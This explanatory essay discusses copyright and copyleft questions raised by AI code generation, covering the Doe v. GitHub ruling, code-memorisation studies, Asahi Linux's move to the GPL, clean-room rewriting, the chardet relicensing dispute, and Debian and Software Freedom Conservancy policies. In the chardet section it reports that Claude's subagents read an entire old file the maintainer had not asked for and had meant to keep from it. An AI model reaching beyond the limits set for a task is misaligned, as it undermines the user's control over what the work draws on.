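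The court rejected it on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), Judge Miller wrote that Copilot creates "new works that never contained that information" rather than removing the information from a copy of an existing work. Somebody who downloads the courier program and deletes the author's name from the top of the file has removed the information, but somebody who types the same 60 lines from memory into an empty file has not, although they may well have infringed the author's copyright.

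The court did not decide whether Copilot's outputs infringe copyright or are derivative works, although the phrase "new works" could suggest that it considered them original. In a passage that CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes, the court held that it is not enough to allege that "a similar or derivative work" lacks the information. The holding therefore applies even if an output is a derivative work. Close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice from an actual copy.

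The court did not rule on AI training. The programmers also had an "input" theory, about the use of their code to train the model, but the court held that they had forfeited it because they had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it (Law360, *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*). CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief on GitHub's side, therefore overstated the result when it announced that the ruling "saves AI Training". *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which also supported GitHub's position, more accurately describes the result as a refusal to stretch a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

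Two claims for breach of contract remain in the trial court. In them, according to a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, the programmers allege that Copilot and Codex, the OpenAI tool behind it, breached open-source licences. The comment calls this arguably the most important part of the case. The programmers will have to show that the companies agreed to the licences as contracts. The companies may also argue that copyright law displaces the claims, as it did in *Genius v. Google*. A promise to credit the author might survive that argument more easily than a promise not to copy, because copyright law gives programmers no general right to credit.

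For now, a GPL author who finds their code in Copilot's output would do better to sue for infringement than to complain about the missing notice. To prove infringement, the author must show that Copilot had access to the code and that the output is similar to it.

### How often models reproduce code

In a 2023 experiment, researchers gave three of OpenAI's early models the signatures of randomly chosen functions from the Linux kernel. A signature is a function's first line, which gives its name and inputs. The models wrote the rest, and a plagiarism checker compared the results with the kernel's code. Fewer than 1% of the samples overlapped with the original by more than 20%, but the average overlap in those samples was above 45%. The checker sometimes reported false matches, and these models are now obsolete.

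A newer measurement also looks for code that a model has reproduced in different words. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, tested four open models in up to five programming languages:

1. They picked functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data, keeping those with meaningful logic, such as a company's business rules.
2. They gave each model a function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, and let the model write the rest.
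3. They gave the same prompt to a closely related model with less exposure to that code, usually an earlier version of the same model.
4. They measured how much of the text matched. They also had an AI agent run the original and the generated function on about ten inputs and compare the results.

A function counted as memorised only if the first model reproduced it and the second did not. By this measure, the models had memorised 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word. They reproduced the behaviour of another 0.3% to 3.4% in code that looked different. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The largest model wrote a completely restructured version that gave the same result in 80% of the tests, while the related model's version never did.

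Like the access requirement, the second model helps to separate copying from code that any competent model would write. The separation is imperfect because some of the functions had already appeared in the second model's training data, and the extra training may simply have made the first model better at programming.

Meeus and colleagues describe any leak of these functions as a real violation of intellectual property, which is too broad for copyright. The near-verbatim copies resemble the first courier function, but many of the restructured ones resemble the second, because they share only the original's behaviour. But a low text-matching score does not prove that a function is safe to use. Text matching missed 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour the largest model had reproduced, and some of those could have kept a protected structure under new wording.

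The percentages are shares of the training functions, and the models received the code that preceded each function in its original file. A user who asks for "a function that prices courier deliveries" gives the model much less context, so the percentages also don't show how often an ordinary answer contains copied code.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models memorised licence texts, which appear in many files, far more often than any other kind of snippet, though usually not word for word. A model may therefore reproduce most of the GPL without attaching the licence to the code it covers.

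### Asahi Linux leaves the MIT licence

When somebody pastes a program into the prompt and asks for a new version, there is little doubt that the model had access to the original. A court would only have to decide how much of the original's expression remains in the new version.

The developers of Asahi Linux, which runs on Apple's newer Macs, had put most of their code under the MIT licence so that other operating systems could reuse it. In November 2026 they announced that they were moving all of it to GPL version 2 or later. According to their statement in Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), people who wanted to replace the project and make money from it had taken unfinished code from the developers' personal repositories. They said some had published the code without credit, and others had published versions "lazily rewritten with LLM assistance" that hid where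 it came from.

The developers' statement that the MIT licence "explicitly allows this" is only partly true. The licence allows a closed, paid product that keeps the copyright notice, and the GPL will prevent that for new code. But publishing the code without the notice already broke the MIT licence, and so did any rewrite that kept a substantial portion of the code but dropped the notice.

The GPL gives Asahi no more control than MIT does over a rewrite that contains none of Asahi's protected expression. The news site It's FOSS, quoted by Slashdot, suggests that copying will be easier to spot if a product's source has to be public. That holds for companies that obey the GPL, but someone who uses a model to hide the origin of code seems unlikely to publish the result. People can also still use the older code under MIT.

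The change creates problems for projects that did nothing wrong. OpenBSD, another free operating system, relies on Asahi's program to start up on Apple's machines, and the BSD community has criticised the move. It's FOSS believes Asahi is the first major project to adopt copyleft specifically because of AI rewriting.

### What a clean room requires

Long before AI, programmers could lawfully replace a program by using a clean room. One team reads the original and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the specification. Compaq used this method in 1982 to make a compatible version of the software that starts an IBM PC.

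The clean-room method works because the team writing the new program has no access to the original code. If the two programs are similar, it is probably because they do the same job or because the specification described too much. Copyright law does not require a clean room, though. The programmer antirez calls it "just an optimization in case of litigation", since a new program that contains no protected expression does not infringe, however it was written.

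A model whose training data included the original can't easily take the second team's place, because it may be able to reproduce parts of the program. Telling the model to ignore the original doesn't change its weights. This is a particular problem for anyone trying to escape copyleft, because GPL programs are public and so likely to be in the training data.

In a stricter AI clean room, one model could write the specification and a second, trained on data that other people can inspect, could write the code. Apertus might be suitable as the second model if a search of its training data found no copy of the program. Somebody would still have to check that the specification described only what the program does and included none of the original code's expression.

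### The chardet rewrite

A March 2026 dispute over chardet shows how much remains open to dispute when code is rewritten without a clean room. Chardet is a Python library that detects a text's character encoding, so that a Japanese or Polish file doesn't appear as gibberish. Mark Pilgrim released the first version in 2006, adapting code from Mozilla under the LGPL. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012, and people download it about 130 million times a month. The LGPL had kept it out of Python's standard library.

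Blanchard used Anthropic's model Claude to rewrite chardet in five days. The changelog dates the new version, 7.0.0, to 2 March. He first released it under MIT, then switched to 0BSD, a licence with almost no conditions. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Pilgrim's objection to the licence change. Pilgrim said the maintainers "have no such right" because they had ample exposure to the old code, and that using "a fancy code generator" did not change that.

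In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard concedes that the process only approximated a clean room. He wrote the requirements after working on the old code for more than a decade. Claude wrote the new code, but it could describe the old design in detail from its training data, with some mistakes. Blanchard told Claude to start from an empty repository and not to use any GPL or LGPL code.

Claude nevertheless read some of the old files. Blanchard directed it to three that he says are essentially his own work, mainly for their data about languages and encodings. Later, Claude's subagents (helper processes it starts itself) read all of a 567-line file to check how some old options worked, although Blanchard had not asked for this. The new detection code had been written two days earlier, so the file cannot have influenced that code.

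Git, the tool that records changes to the code, attributes 510 of those 567 lines to Blanchard. This is limited evidence that he wrote them, because Git attributes a line to whoever last changed it, even if they only reformatted it. But he is free to relicense any of the old code that he did write, on any terms.

He also compared the new version with the old ones using three tools:

| Tool | Result for version 7.0.0 | What it can miss |
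|---|---|---|
| Git's record of authors | No lines credited to Pilgrim | Code that someone has retyped or reworded |
| JPlag, which ignores names and formatting | Average similarity of 0.04% to version 6.0.0, and at most 1.30% | A copied design in different statements |
| Copydetect, which compares files | Average similarity of 3.30% to version 6.0.0, and 59% for one three-line file | A copied design in different statements |

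Corbet explains why such scores may not settle whether new code derives from old code. If Claude had translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the similarity would have been low, but most people would agree that the result was derived from the original.

Blanchard's better evidence is the difference in design, because a translation would have kept the old library's design. The old library ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score. The new one passes the text through twelve steps in order, and each step either gives an answer or rules out some encodings. Blanchard found that Google's and Firefox's independently written detectors use similar general techniques. Under the *Altai* test, a court would probably filter out those techniques as methods. Some overlap remains, such as a table of equivalent encodings, but he argues that these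 equivalences are facts.

On this evidence, version 7.0.0 is probably not a derivative work. Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, sees no basis for requiring the LGPL here (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fontana noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from the old versions in the new one. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks he is probably right about copyright, and that people were also angry about a breach of the community's expectations. Much of that anger concerned the name. Corbet thinks far fewer people would have objected if Blanchard had called the new library something else.

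Meeker also suggests that an AI can help with a clean room by acting as a neutral party between the specification's author and the new program. Claude had no stake in the result, but it had access to the original code, which a clean room is meant to prevent. Blanchard's case depends on how different the new code is from the original, and he would need the same evidence if he had written it all himself.

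The GPL depends on copyright, so this kind of rewriting helps people who want to remove copyleft more than people who want to add it. Blanchard says that using 0BSD avoids the question of whether anyone owns the generated code.

### Malus

Around the same time, many programmers shared a website called Malus that offered "Clean Room as a Service". It claimed its AI robots could recreate any open-source project from scratch and deliver "Legally distinct code with corporate-friendly licensing". In *Malus*, Meeker considers the site a hoax, partly because no real company would be foolish enough to describe its product that way. The joke reflects a fear that copyleft will stop working if anyone can cheaply replace a GPL program.

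Meeker argues that copyleft will survive because replacing a program is usually a bad business decision. A company that rewrote Linux to avoid the GPL would have to fix its own bugs, find its own security holes and train engineers on a system that nobody else uses. She cites a Linux Foundation estimate that a private version of an open-source project costs an average of $258,000 in labour per release cycle. She thinks most companies share their improvements to save money, and that the threat of a lawsuit has long been a secondary reason.

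This argument is convincing for Linux but less so for chardet, which now has about 4,000 lines of Python. Blanchard was already chardet's maintainer, and his users received the rewrite as an ordinary update, so he was not left with a private version to maintain alone. AI may also make private versions easier to maintain, just as it made them easier to write. Small, stable libraries are therefore more exposed to AI rewrites than operating systems are.

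Meeker accepts that dual licensing is under threat. Few customers will pay for an exemption from the GPL if they can have a model write a replacement for less.

### Debian and the Software Freedom Conservancy

Free-software projects have to decide what generated code to accept before courts have answered these questions. In April 2025, the developer Thorsten Glaser proposed that Debian treat a model's outputs as derivative works of all its training data and the prompt. Under the proposal, generated code could "at most be as free as the model itself", and a program written with Copilot's help could not enter Debian's main collection, whatever its licence.

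Glaser argues that a model, like a compiler or a lossy compression program, runs on a deterministic machine, so its output is a mechanical transformation of what went in. Another participant in the discussion replies that a program could also mechanically count the words in a novel, or print the number 7 whatever the novel contained, and neither result would be a derivative work. The reply is right, because neither result contains any of the novelist's expression.

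The part of Glaser's rule about prompts is easier to defend, because an answer often contains much of the code that the user supplied.

geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, objected that the rule was "hugely impractical", since Debian probably already included some AI-assisted code and would have to search for it. Geofft also worried that it could harm free software. Free-software developers often study how a closed program behaves and write a compatible one. If Debian argued that learning from a work is enough to make the result a derivative, the owners of closed programs could use the same argument against it. Other participants suggested a strict rule that would expire after a few years unless Debian renewed it. That would limit the legal risk without committing the project to a theory that courts may reject.

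Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, takes nearly the opposite view. In a comment that Blanchard quotes, he does not recommend rejecting AI-written programs over legal risk if somebody has verified their "low-similarity to other works". He compares AI to a blender whose product nobody can trace to a single source. That comparison fits most outputs, but not the ones that reproduce a function nearly word for word, so his advice depends on the similarity check. As Corbet's Lisp example shows, the check has to cover a program's design as well as its text.

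In *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC* (2026), the Software Freedom Conservancy supports projects that refuse generated code but asks them to be polite to people who submit it. It warns against concluding that models are "copyright-washing-machines that ruin copyleft", though it doesn't settle how training affects the licence of a model's output. It notes that most people start by pointing a model at an existing codebase, and says that if this codebase is under copyleft, their changes must carry the same licence.

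That rule is sound for a patch distributed with the program, but it is harder to apply to a case like chardet, where the new code began in an empty repository and the prompt included only a few old files.

The Conservancy also recommends releasing generated code under a copyleft licence, preferably one compatible with many others. This would reduce the harm if a model had copied from a GPL program, because the new program would already be on similar terms. But the copied code might still be under an incompatible licence, or its author's notice might be missing.

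Its most practical advice is to record which model a contributor used and how, and to archive the prompts and notes as if they were part of the program's corresponding source. Such records can help either side in a dispute. Blanchard's transcripts, for example, support his claim that the detection code came first, but they also show that Claude read a file he had meant to keep from it.
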